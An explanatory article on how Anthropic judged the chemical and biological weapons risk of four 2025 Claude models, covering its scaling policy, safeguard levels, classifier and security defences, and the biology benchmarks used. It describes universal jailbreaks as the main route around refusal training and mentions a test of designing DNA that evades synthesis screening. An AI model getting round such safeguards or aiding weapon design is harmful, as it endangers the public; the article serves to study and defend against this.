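# How Anthropic judged the chemical and biological weapons risk of Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5

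## Anthropic's safety levels and how a model is assigned one

Anthropic, an American AI company, released four of its Claude large language models between August and November 2025: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Before each release, it had to judge how much the model could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, because this determined which safeguards the model needed. It explained its reasoning in a system card, the report it publishes with a model to describe the tests and the release decision. Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 under its baseline safeguards, called ASL-2, and the other three models under a stricter set, called ASL-3. It concluded that all four models fell short of the threshold above ASL-3, which is substantial help to a state weapons program.

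Anthropic made these decisions under its own rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023. The policy ties a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards the company must have in place, an idea that came from METR, an AI safety nonprofit. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside account of the policy's history, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. No law required this commitment, and *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical essay, noted that the United States had no binding regulation of the most advanced AI systems in May 2025.

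Anthropic has revised the policy many times, but version 2.2 governed all four decisions. In its list of versions, Anthropic dates version 2.2 to May 14, 2025 and the next version, 3.0, to February 24, 2026.

### Levels and thresholds

An AI Safety Level (ASL) is a set of safeguards. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), each level includes a deployment standard, which limits what people can do with the model, and a security standard, which protects the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft. A thief could run the model without any safeguards. Until October 2024, Anthropic also used "ASL" for the models themselves. Since then, "an ASL-3 model" can only mean a model that Anthropic runs under ASL-3 safeguards, so the label does not indicate how dangerous the model is.

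A capability threshold is an ability, fixed in advance, that would make the existing safeguards inadequate and trigger a move up a level. Anthropic set two such thresholds for CBRN weapons.

CBRN-3 is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons". A model that crosses this threshold needs both halves of ASL-3, and the system cards often call CBRN-3 the ASL-3 threshold. In an appendix, Anthropic compares what attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources available in 2023. It assumes the attackers have funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start.

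The appendix refers to help in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" weapons, while the main text uses "and". Read literally, the "or" sets a lower threshold, because a model could cross it by helping with only one stage. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold, and it keeps a confidential list of the particular capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards. Outsiders therefore can't check a model against everything that Anthropic checks.

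In the system cards, Anthropic again uses a 2023 baseline, measuring success relative to the tools available that year. Anthropic explained that it wanted to know how much risk the current generations of AI models create, and admitted that the comparison is hard to make in practice. If the baseline moved forward each year, each new model might be only a little more helpful than the last, and these small steps could add up to a large increase in risk without any single model crossing the CBRN-3 threshold. With a fixed baseline, a model can cross the threshold even if a competitor already sells something just as capable.

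CBRN-4, which the cards also call the ASL-4 threshold, is the ability to "substantially uplift CBRN development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs", for example by designing novel weapons or greatly speeding up existing work. The working definition in version 2.2 covers only biology. To meet it, a model would have to raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Anthropic replaced this threshold in 2026.

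### What ASL-3 adds to ASL-2

Until May 2025, every Claude model ran under ASL-2. For deployment, Anthropic trains an ASL-2 model to refuse harmful requests, automatically detects misuse, enforces a usage policy and filters the data that customers submit for fine-tuning. For security, it aims to stop most opportunistic attackers. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the statement that accompanied the first ASL-3 release, ASL-3 should hold up against sophisticated attackers without state backing.

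Users can get around refusal training with a jailbreak, a way of prompting that leads the model to disregard its training. A universal jailbreak works across most questions in a domain, so an attacker can use it repeatedly to get more help. When Anthropic first committed to an ASL-3 deployment standard, such jailbreaks were "widely accessible and easy for almost anyone to use", according to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). The new safeguards are mainly meant to make them harder to obtain and use.

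The most important ASL-3 safeguard is a set of classifiers, which are separate language models that read the user's input and Claude's output in real time and block a narrow class of harmful information. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company classed possible uses as prohibited, clearly permissible, or permissible but close to dangerous. It then generated artificial examples of each group and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. ASL-3 is meant to cover all CBRN weapons, but in May 2025 the classifiers covered only biological ones, and Anthropic was still considering whether to extend them to other CBRN threats.

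Several other measures back up the classifiers. Slower, more powerful monitors scan past traffic for jailbreaks that the real-time system missed. Anthropic pays between $1,500 and $26,000 to people who report universal jailbreaks, and hires outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for them. When it learns of one, it can often adjust the classifiers within one to ten days. It also exempts some vetted organizations whose legitimate work the classifiers would otherwise block.

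The policy calls for safeguards that are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the capability. Anthropic acknowledged that there is more than one reasonable way to read that phrase and chose a qualitative reading, under which it had to identify the most likely paths by which AI could help individuals make and use these weapons, and put "significant obstacles" in the way. It considered a stricter reading, under which it would have to guard against every path or stop every attempt, but rejected it as out of proportion to the benefits. That position is defensible, though it means Anthropic chose the interpretation against which it then graded itself.

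The reading also assumes, as Anthropic expects, that a non-expert attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. This expectation is why Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks. It acknowledged that protection would be weaker if a small amount of advice were enough to do serious harm. There is some direct evidence that the classifiers work on easy cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 records that the ASL-3 safeguards blocked every harmful answer when the company re-ran a set of plainly harmful biology requests on Claude Opus 4. However, those were simple, single requests, and a determined attacker would also try other methods.

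The security half is more conventional. Anthropic described more than 100 new controls. An employee who needs access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires after a limited time. Company devices run only approved software. The most unusual control, which Anthropic described as preliminary, limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are large, a low enough limit would slow copying enough for Anthropic to notice and stop it.

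Anthropic did not design ASL-3 security to stop state programs that target the company specifically, or a handful of other groups with state-level resources. It justified this by saying that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase those groups' ability to do harm. The judgment that a model has not reached CBRN-4 therefore supports both the decision not to require ASL-4 and the decision to exclude the strongest attackers from ASL-3 security. If that judgment were wrong, a model that is useful to a state weapons program would be poorly protected against theft by that program.

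Version 2.2 made only one change to the policy, which narrowed this standard further. Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic argued that the CBRN-3 danger comes from large numbers of people getting unguarded access, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft.

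### The missing ASL-4 standard

By late 2025 Anthropic had not written an ASL-4 standard. In version 2.2, it said only that it expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 deployment and security safeguards, and that it planned to describe them in a future update. Its only indication of what they would involve was a parenthetical remark, under the separate threshold for automated AI research, that ASL-4 security would protect against weight theft by state-level adversaries.

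Anthropic made no such update while version 2.2 was in force. When it rewrote the policy, it explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had "intentionally left the later ASLs (ASL-4 and beyond) largely undefined", hoping to define them once it knew more. It has since moved away from that idea, and in an appendix to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) it calls a specific list of controls for future capability levels "overly rigid".

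In March 2025, with version 2.1, Anthropic also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. It reasoned that dangerous capabilities do not come in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

Anthropic still had to describe the safeguards for a threshold before it trained or deployed any model that reached it. If the company had found in autumn 2025 that a model was at CBRN-4, it would have had to write the standard and then meet it before releasing the model, because no stronger set of protections existed yet. That would presumably have taken months. This doesn't show that the company's verdicts on CBRN-4 were wrong, but the opposite verdict would have been a serious burden on the company.

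### When a new model needs testing

Not every release requires a full round of tests. Anthropic begins with a preliminary assessment, which asks whether the model is "notably more capable" than the last one to go through comprehensive testing. It counts as notably more capable if either of two conditions holds:

- On automated tests in risky domains, it performs as well as if Anthropic had used at least four times the effective compute.
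- Six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities have accumulated.

If neither condition holds, Anthropic does not have to do further testing, although the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, can order it.

Effective compute combines the amount of computation used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. If a developer doubles both, effective compute goes up by a factor of four. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic estimated that the training compute of leading models had grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year and the efficiency of algorithms by about 2.8. Together, these make effective compute grow nearly 12 times a year, so a fourfold increase takes a little under seven months. The two conditions are therefore roughly equivalent for a developer that keeps up with the frontier.

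Both measures are crude. In the policy's notes, Anthropic called effective compute a fairly new concept that it might replace, and explained that it counts six calendar months because it cannot measure how much fine-tuning improves a model. The interval was three months until October 2024, when Anthropic lengthened it because, it reported, the shorter one pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing well.

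A model that meets the standard goes through a comprehensive assessment, which ideally finishes within about a month. Anthropic must make a convincing case that it has identified the most likely and consequential ways of causing harm. It must also try hard to draw out the skills needed to cause that harm, and its tests must give strong evidence that the model lacks them. Because an attacker might jailbreak or steal the model, the testers use "helpful-only" versions, which have no harmlessness training, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. The testers also informally forecast how much the results might improve before the next round.

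### Ruling out and ruling in

Anthropic divides these tests into two kinds. Most are rule-out tests, which can only establish that a model falls below a threshold. If the model does badly, the testers can conclude that it lacks a capability it would need to cross the threshold. A rule-in test is meant to establish that a model has crossed the threshold. It is much harder and usually involves an uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and a control group attempts it with only the internet.

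A high score on a rule-out test does not amount to a positive result on a rule-in test. If a model can answer difficult questions about virology, missing knowledge won't be what holds an attacker back. But correct answers don't establish that a novice with the model's help could get through a long process in which any of several steps can fail. Anthropic was unsure how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with theoretical knowledge. On one set of virology tasks, it set the rule-out threshold at 50% and the rule-in threshold at 80%. A score between the two meant only that Anthropic had to look at other evidence.

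Under the policy, Anthropic must treat a model as having crossed the CBRN-3 threshold unless it can show that the model is sufficiently far below it. The company foresaw that there might be "a substantial period" in which models were not demonstrably close to the threshold but it still could not rule the risk out. Anthropic may therefore release a model under ASL-3 because it found a dangerous capability, or because it has no tests left that the model fails and so cannot rule one out.

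Similarly, before releasing a model under ASL-3, Anthropic must carry out a follow-up assessment and confirm that the model is sufficiently far from CBRN-4. The decision depended on ruling out CBRN-3 for Haiku 4.5 and CBRN-4 for the other three models.

### Who decides

Anthropic decides a model's safety level internally. As the company described the process in May 2025, its Frontier Red Team tests the model for dangerous capabilities and reports its findings. The Alignment Stress Testing team independently reviews and critiques the report. The report and critique then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the final decision.

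Snapshots of a model, saved at different points in its training, were strong in different areas. As a precaution, the report included the scores of every snapshot, not just those of the version Anthropic meant to release.

Before the model is released, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must share their decision with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. Anthropic also seeks comments from outside experts, and about once a year it commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether its verdicts were correct. The Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive resolves any unintentional ambiguity in the policy. Outsiders assessing a verdict have to rely mostly on the system card, which omits some CBRN results and thresholds that Anthropic considers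 too sensitive to publish.

### The position in May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 together in May 2025 but assigned them different safety levels. In a small trial with groups of eight to ten people, participants wrote a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Those with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those with Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Anthropic had judged in advance that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, but it considered the Opus 4 result too close to that limit to rule out CBRN-3. Outside experts who tested Opus 4 also found that it substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process, though it still made critical errors.

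Opus 4 became the first Claude model to run under ASL-3, while Sonnet 4 stayed under ASL-2. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, and called the new safeguards a "precautionary, provisional action". It was confident that the model did not need ASL-4. Anthropic continued testing Opus 4 against CBRN-3 and left open the possibility of returning it to ASL-2 if the results allowed.

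## The biology tests the four cards share

Anthropic ran the same set of automated biology tests on all four models that it had already run on Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. These were the only biology tests it ran on Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. For Opus 4.5 it added a bioinformatics test, expert red teaming and a trial with human participants. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* and *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* mostly list scores and refer readers to longer cards for the methods.

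Five of the tests concern CBRN-3: two long virology tasks, a set of virology questions with images, a test of evading DNA screening, and part of the public benchmark LAB-Bench. For CBRN-4, Anthropic used a set of creative biology questions and six computational biology tasks.

### Drawing out a model's best performance

A low score is good evidence that a model lacks a skill only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. A model might fail to analyze a DNA sequence, for instance, only because it lacks the software. Anthropic therefore gave its models specialist biology tools for the longer tasks and search tools for most knowledge questions. In most tests it also let them reason at length before answering, and it studied their failures and rewrote its prompts to address them.

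Anthropic also tests helpful-only versions, so that refusals don't lower the scores. On one of the long virology tasks, Opus 4.1 scored lower than Opus 4, and Anthropic later explained that it had not used a helpful-only version of Opus 4.1. But on the other virology task, Anthropic found that the finished versions of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 outscored the helpful-only versions, so it makes sense to run both and report the better result.

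Anthropic used different rules to choose which scores to report for Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. For Opus 4.5, it reported the highest score that any snapshot achieved on each test, so the published scores may come from different versions of the model. For Haiku 4.5, it reported the scores of the one snapshot that did best on most tests. Small differences between the two models' scores therefore mean little.

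### The long-form virology tasks

These two tasks come closest to the threat behind CBRN-3. In each, the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps, on the complex process of acquiring a particular pathogen. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention organization, developed task 1, and Signature Science developed task 2, both with the consulting firm Deloitte. Both tasks include designing genetic sequences and laboratory protocols. Anthropic grades the output by how close it is, in molecular terms, to a working solution.

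The 50% rule-out threshold and the 80% rule-in threshold apply to the total for both parts, and a score above 80% isn't conclusive by itself. Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each scored above 80% on at least one of the two tasks, while Haiku 4.5 did so on neither.

Anthropic has not published the formula that combines the two parts, but the figures suggest that it multiplies them. On task 2, Anthropic gave Haiku 4.5 a score of 0.19 for sequence design, 0.87 for protocol design and 0.17 overall:

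0.19 × 0.87 = 0.165, or about 0.17

The Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.1 cards contain nine sets of figures like this, covering four models. In every set, the product is within 0.01 of the published total, a gap that rounding could explain. The formula is inferred from the published figures, but it fits Anthropic's statement that a model must complete all the subtasks accurately to succeed.

If Anthropic had averaged the two parts instead of multiplying them, Haiku 4.5 would have scored 0.53 on task 2, just above the 50% line, and the result would not have counted as a rule-out. With multiplication, a low score on either part keeps the total low. A model that scores equally on both parts needs about 0.71 on each for a total of 50%, and about 0.89 on each for 80%.

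Multiplying the scores makes sense if an attacker would depend on the model for both parts, since the attempt fails if either part fails. But it understates how much the model would help someone who already had one of the two skills. On the protocol part of task 2, Haiku 4.5 did slightly better than Sonnet 4 (0.87 against 0.84), even though Sonnet 4's combined score was more than three times Haiku 4.5's.

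Anthropic reports a "max of 5" score for task 1 and a "pass@5" score for task 2, and defines neither. Normally, "max of 5" means the best score from five attempts, and "pass@5" means the probability that at least one of five attempts succeeds. Both are more generous than an average. If a model succeeds on 30% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its pass@5 is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. A high score can therefore look more alarming than it is, because the model may still fail most of the time. But these measures are a cautious choice for a rule-out test, because a model that fails five times in a row probably can't do the task reliably.

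### Virology questions with images

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how well a model troubleshoots practical problems in a virology laboratory. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and offers several statements about it. The model must select all the correct statements and none of the wrong ones to get the question right.

SecureBio explains how it built the test in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Sixty-eight virologists contributed more than 500 questions based on their laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited them, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. This left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

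SecureBio also gave virologists questions tailored to their specialties, and the virologists averaged 22.1%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. The average is low partly because an answer counts as correct only if it judges every statement in the question correctly. Questions contain four to ten statements, so someone who guessed true or false for each would get a four-statement question right one time in 16, and a ten-statement question right about one time in 1,000.

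Anthropic set its threshold at this expert average, and all four models exceed it. The threshold was out of date well before these releases. SecureBio found that the first model to beat the median expert came out in February 2024, 18 months before Opus 4.1. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 and found that the top score on VCT's text-only questions more than quadrupled over that period. Anthropic considered the test saturated by May 2025. It left VCT out of the Opus 4.1 card, and by Sonnet 4.5 it was including the test mainly to compare models.

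The research group Epoch AI disagreed that VCT was saturated. Its review of eight AI companies' tests, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, pointed out that the best score at the time was only 43.8%. Anthropic seems to have used "saturated" to mean that models had passed the threshold, and Epoch AI to mean that they were close to a perfect score. Each is right by its own definition, so VCT can't help rule out CBRN-3 for any of the four models, but it can still indicate whether one of them knows more practical virology than another.

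Higher scores are also harder to interpret. The answer key reflects a consensus among a few virologists, and SecureBio found some questions on which AI models consistently gave a different answer. VCT also doesn't directly measure how dangerous a model is. It covers methods that virologists use every day for beneficial research, and SecureBio left out some material that it considered too hazardous. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a newer model, likewise treats VCT as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of whether a model could help someone through a whole attack.

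### Evading DNA synthesis screening

Companies that make DNA to order screen it for dangerous sequences. SecureBio's test measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that would assemble into a working virus and get past this screening. Anthropic ran the test on ten pathogens and scored the designs on five criteria of varying importance, which cover whether a design would work at each stage of assembly and how likely it is to evade a standard screening algorithm.

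A model reaches the threshold if, for at least one pathogen, it produces a complete and workable design that evades several screening methods. Anthropic considers a model close to the threshold if it can evade at least one method and meet most of the criteria for assembly. No Claude model up to and including Opus 4.5 reached the threshold. The models could produce some designs that would assemble and others that would evade screening, but none that would do both.

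As in the long-form tasks, a model can do well on most of the test and still fail. By October 2025, Anthropic counted four of the five criteria as saturated or nearly saturated for Sonnet 4, which it ran under ASL-2, so the rule-out depends mostly on the fifth. If a later model mastered that criterion too, Anthropic probably could no longer use the test to rule out CBRN-3.

Anthropic has also changed the scoring, using six criteria in May 2025 and five since August. In the Opus 4.1 card, it disclosed an error that had produced incorrect scores on two criteria in the May card, and published corrected figures.

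### The LAB-Bench subset

LAB-Bench is a public multiple-choice benchmark from FutureHouse that tests skills useful across biology research. Anthropic uses four of its tasks, which cover interpreting figures, understanding protocols, manipulating DNA sequences and planning molecular cloning (copying and combining pieces of DNA). A model reaches Anthropic's threshold if it matches or beats the human baseline on all four.

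None of the four models did so, because all of them fell short on interpreting figures. Opus 4.5 scored below the human baseline even with a tool for cropping images to focus on part of a figure. Poor scores on figures are a weak reason to rule out CBRN-3. A person using the model could look at the figure and describe it, so the model's trouble with figures may not hinder an attacker much.

Anthropic ran LAB-Bench without search or bioinformatics tools, so the scores may understate what a well-equipped model could do. But Epoch AI considered LAB-Bench much less informative about the risk of bioweapons than VCT, because FutureHouse had not designed it to measure dangerous abilities. FutureHouse wrote the protocol questions by introducing errors into published protocols for the model to find. Epoch AI doubted that these errors resemble the mistakes people make in real laboratories, and noted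 that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

Models may also have seen the answers, because the benchmark is public. Zhang and colleagues used LAB-Bench in a study with human participants, a few of whom found some of its questions posted in full online. Those questions may also have ended up in models' training data.

### Creative biology

SecureBio wrote these questions to test the unusual knowledge needed to engineer biological systems in creative ways. The questions are about harmless systems so that the test doesn't spread dangerous information. This makes the test only an indirect measure of whether a model could help design a new weapon, and Anthropic describes it as a weak one.

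Anthropic has never set a threshold for this test. It expects that a model with a low score could not help much with creative weapons development, but it does not know what score should cause concern. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had no results from human experts, only an estimate from SecureBio's researchers that experts would score about 10%. By the time of Opus 4.5, SecureBio had given a subset of the questions to biologists with PhDs, who scored 14%. Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 all scored around 50%. If Anthropic had used expert performance as the threshold, as it did for VCT, all three would have exceeded it by a wide margin.

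Anthropic compared each model with earlier Claude models, and treated a similar score as weak evidence that the new model had not reached CBRN-4. It recognized that small improvements could add up unnoticed, which it called a "frog-boiling effect". The average score rose from 0.41 for Sonnet 3.7 to 0.52 for Opus 4.5, but each step was smaller than the margin of error, which was usually about 0.08. Anthropic has no fixed baseline for this test like the 2023 baseline for CBRN-3, and it does not treat the test as strong evidence that a model is below CBRN-4. In a later system card, Anthropic lists an uplift trial on creative biology alongside the automated questions.

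A model's answers to the same question also vary a lot. Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but scored 0.81 when Anthropic counted only the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic considers the average more realistic because an attacker could not tell which answers were correct.

That is a reasonable argument, but it should also apply, at least in part, to the long-form virology tasks, where Anthropic reports the best of several attempts. A novice might not recognize the best of five plans either, so the high scores on those tasks may overstate how much the model would help a novice.

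### Short-horizon computational biology tasks

Anthropic developed these six tasks with Faculty, an AI company. Each requires several steps of computer-based analysis or design related to pathogens. The model works in an isolated environment with standard bioinformatics software, and it has to search large databases and fix its own mistakes. Graders can give partial credit, which lets the model choose its own approach but complicates scoring.

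Outside partners helped set a lower and an upper bound for each task. Anthropic explained that a model scoring below the lower bound clearly cannot do the task, while one scoring above the upper bound is succeeding at it. An average score below the lower bound counts as evidence that the model has not reached CBRN-4, and a score between the bounds is inconclusive.

Opus 4.1 scored below the lower bound on four of the six tasks, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 did so on three. The bounds for each task may be fixed in advance, but the overall verdict depends on judgment because Anthropic has not published a rule for how many tasks a model must fail before the whole set counts as a rule-out. It decided that three were enough for Sonnet 4.5, although it noted that the model was "trending towards the ability" to speed up some of this work.

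Some of the tasks also suffer from data leakage. A model can score very well on them by finding the answer in the scientific literature, or by recalling it from training, without doing the analysis. Anthropic wants to know whether a model could help with new pathogens, for which no published answer exists, and these scores provide little evidence of that.

Leaked answers raise scores, so they are more likely to cause a false alarm than to make a dangerous model look safe. But they also give Anthropic a reason to dismiss high scores, and outsiders cannot check which scores are due to leakage. Anthropic reported the problem in May 2025 and expected to keep improving the test to address it. It reported the same problem and plan in September, when it released Sonnet 4.5.

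### Test scores and laboratory ability

The broadest objection to these tests is that they require no laboratory work. Epoch AI identified two barriers that the companies' tests mostly miss. One is the physical skill that people acquire only by doing experiments, and the other is access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up without attracting attention. Epoch AI thought skeptics might be overstating both, because virologists do not seem to consider physical skill much more important than other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories.

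Epoch AI also criticized how little companies disclose. Outsiders can examine sample questions from public benchmarks, but models soon scored too high on most of these for them to be useful. Companies describe their private tests so briefly that readers largely have to trust the results, even though companies have an incentive to underreport dangerous abilities. Anthropic describes several of its most important tests this briefly, including the long-form virology tasks. Epoch AI still found Anthropic more open than its competitors. Anthropic reported ten kinds of biological test for Opus 4, compared with four from OpenAI for o3 and o4-mini, and four of the eight companies had apparently published nothing on the subject.

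Epoch AI concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. But the tests didn't rule out that possibility either, so Epoch AI considered Anthropic largely justified in activating ASL-3 for Opus 4.

Anthropic acknowledges some of the same uncertainty. The experts it surveyed generally agreed that tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words, is important, but some thought it might be overstated as a barrier. Anthropic is also unsure how much an improvement on a test would help someone in the real world, and relies on a probabilistic model for its best estimates. It has funded longer studies on the role of laboratory skills.

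These doubts matter more for high scores than for low ones. Epoch AI considers poor benchmark results a good sign that a model adds little risk, but calls good results "highly ambiguous".

Research with human participants supports this reading. Zhang and colleagues gave novices a range of biology problems, including VCT, LAB-Bench and long-form virology questions. The novices were about four times as accurate with AI models as with the internet alone, but the models often did better on their own than the novices did using them. An automated score can therefore overstate what a novice would achieve with the model.

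Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that strong results on tests such as VCT and LAB-Bench may overestimate how useful models are in the laboratory. They had 153 novices work on laboratory tasks for eight weeks, and 5.2% of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

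However, so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled results from all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants could use Opus 4 throughout but got Opus 4.1 only in the final week, and the trial ended before Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 or Opus 4.5.

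## Claude Opus 4.1: voluntary tests on an incremental update

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, less than three months after Opus 4. It called the model an incremental improvement and published a 22-page supplement to the May system card instead of a full new one. In that supplement, the *System Card Addendum* (2025), Anthropic kept Opus 4.1 under ASL-3 as a precaution and concluded that the model remained below CBRN-4.

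Anthropic argued that it was not required to do a new assessment, because Opus 4.1 was not "notably more capable" than Opus 4. It ran automated tests anyway, to track the model's progress and check its own safety assumptions. The two models scored about the same, so Anthropic treated its conclusions about Opus 4 as still valid.

The "notably more capable" rule has two conditions. Outsiders can easily check the first, six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning, because that much could not have accumulated since May. The second, a fourfold increase in effective compute, is harder to check because Anthropic gave no estimate for either model. Anthropic stated that Opus 4.1 did not meet this condition and said the test results were consistent with that.

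Anthropic kept Opus 4.1 under ASL-3, so a higher score on a CBRN-3 test would not have changed its safeguards. Only evidence about CBRN-4 could have, and Anthropic gave priority to the tests meant to rule out that threshold. Anthropic confirmed in the Sonnet 4.5 card that it had never determined whether Opus 4.1 had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold.

Anthropic left out everything that needed human participants, including uplift trials and expert red teaming. It also skipped tests it considered saturated. Government partners did no new testing before the release, and Anthropic relied on their earlier assessments of Opus 4. In the addendum, Anthropic did not specify what result would have led it to order a full assessment.

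### The scores

Anthropic reported these biology results for the two models:

| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Creative biology | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Computational biology tasks below the lower bound | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Long-form virology task 1 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Long-form virology task 2 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| LAB-Bench: protocols | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| LAB-Bench: DNA sequences | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| LAB-Bench: cloning | 0.55 | 0.56 |
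| LAB-Bench: figures | 0.48 | 0.46 |

Only the top two rows are directly relevant to CBRN-4. On creative biology, each score has a margin of error of 0.09. If the two errors are independent, the margin of error for the difference between the models is √(0.09² + 0.09²), or about 0.13. The test could have missed a real improvement of 0.1, nearly as large as the rise from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.5. Both models answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison might be more precise, but Anthropic did not publish one.

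Opus 4.1 made minor gains on two of the six computational biology tasks. One was a task where every model tested scored below the lower bound, so the other must have been one of the two tasks where models were already doing better. Anthropic had reported in May that half of the Claude 4 models' outputs on one of those two tasks beat the lower bound, as did a substantial number on the other. Its August summary, that performance was "well below ASL-4 thresholds", fits the other four tasks better than these two.

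Scores for the same model also vary between documents. Opus 4's creative biology score is 0.45 in the May and September cards but 0.47 in the August addendum. Its score on virology task 2 is 0.75 in the September card but 0.72 in the two earlier documents. These discrepancies are as large as most of the differences between the two models, so the table supports only the claim that they are about equally capable.

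The Virology Capabilities Test fits the same pattern. Anthropic left it out of the addendum but later published scores of 42.9% for Opus 4.1 and 41.1% for Opus 4. In *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) attributed most of the differences across the addendum to measurement error and random fluctuation. He thought it "very clear" that the model did not need ASL-4.

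### The corrected screening scores

On the DNA screening test, Opus 4.1 saturated two of the five criteria and did about as well as Opus 4 on the other three. Anthropic noted that the model was still far from reliably satisfying criteria 1 and 4. It added in a footnote that the May card had shown incorrect scores for those two criteria, and that the new chart corrected them for all models.

The error matters because these criteria keep the models from passing the test. It also casts doubt on an explanation Anthropic gave in May. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 appeared to do worse than older models on criterion 1, which Anthropic attributed to "differences in how the newer models approach molecular biology techniques". The apparent drop may instead have come from a mistake in the data. In August, Anthropic did not disclose the error's size or direction, or whether the drop remained after the correction.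 It also did not make clear whether it had scored the models wrongly or only drawn the chart wrongly.

Anthropic revised the May card on September 2, after finding the error. The list of changes includes a correction to some coding results but none to the screening scores. The revised card still gives the original explanation for the drop and does not mention the error.

The correction probably doesn't change either model's safety level. The test concerns CBRN-3, and both models already had ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic also did not withdraw its May finding that no model completed the whole task in any trial. But nobody outside the company could have caught the mistake from what it had published.

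### The missing helpful-only model

The largest change in the table is on virology task 2, where the score fell from 0.72 to 0.67. The entire drop came from sequence design, which fell from 0.91 to 0.85, while the protocol score stayed at 0.79. In August, Anthropic called this slightly poorer performance and wrote that the lower scores on some tests were "within expected performance fluctuations".

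In September, Anthropic gave a different reason, writing under a chart in the Sonnet 4.5 card that Opus 4.1 had scored lower "because we did not use a helpful-only model for that evaluation". This implies that safety training lowered the score, presumably because the model refused part of the task.

Anthropic already knew that this could happen, because Sonnet 4 had refused part of the same task in May and Anthropic had used a helpful-only version to complete it. In August, it compared Opus 4's reported score, which was the best result across several snapshots, with the score of a version of Opus 4.1 that still had its safety training.

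Opus 4.1 was also somewhat more likely than Opus 4 to refuse. On simple requests that clearly broke the usage policy, Anthropic found that the share of harmful responses fell from 2.73% to 1.24%. In separate simulated conversations, Opus 4.1 cooperated with extreme misuse about 25% less often. These changes improve a model in public use, but they make its scores a poorer guide to what someone could do with a jailbroken or stolen copy.

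Anthropic did not break its policy by testing this way, because version 2.2 requires testing without harmlessness training only in a comprehensive assessment, and this was a voluntary check. But if the September explanation is right, 0.67 is a minimum for what Opus 4.1 could do, and the model might have matched or beaten Opus 4.

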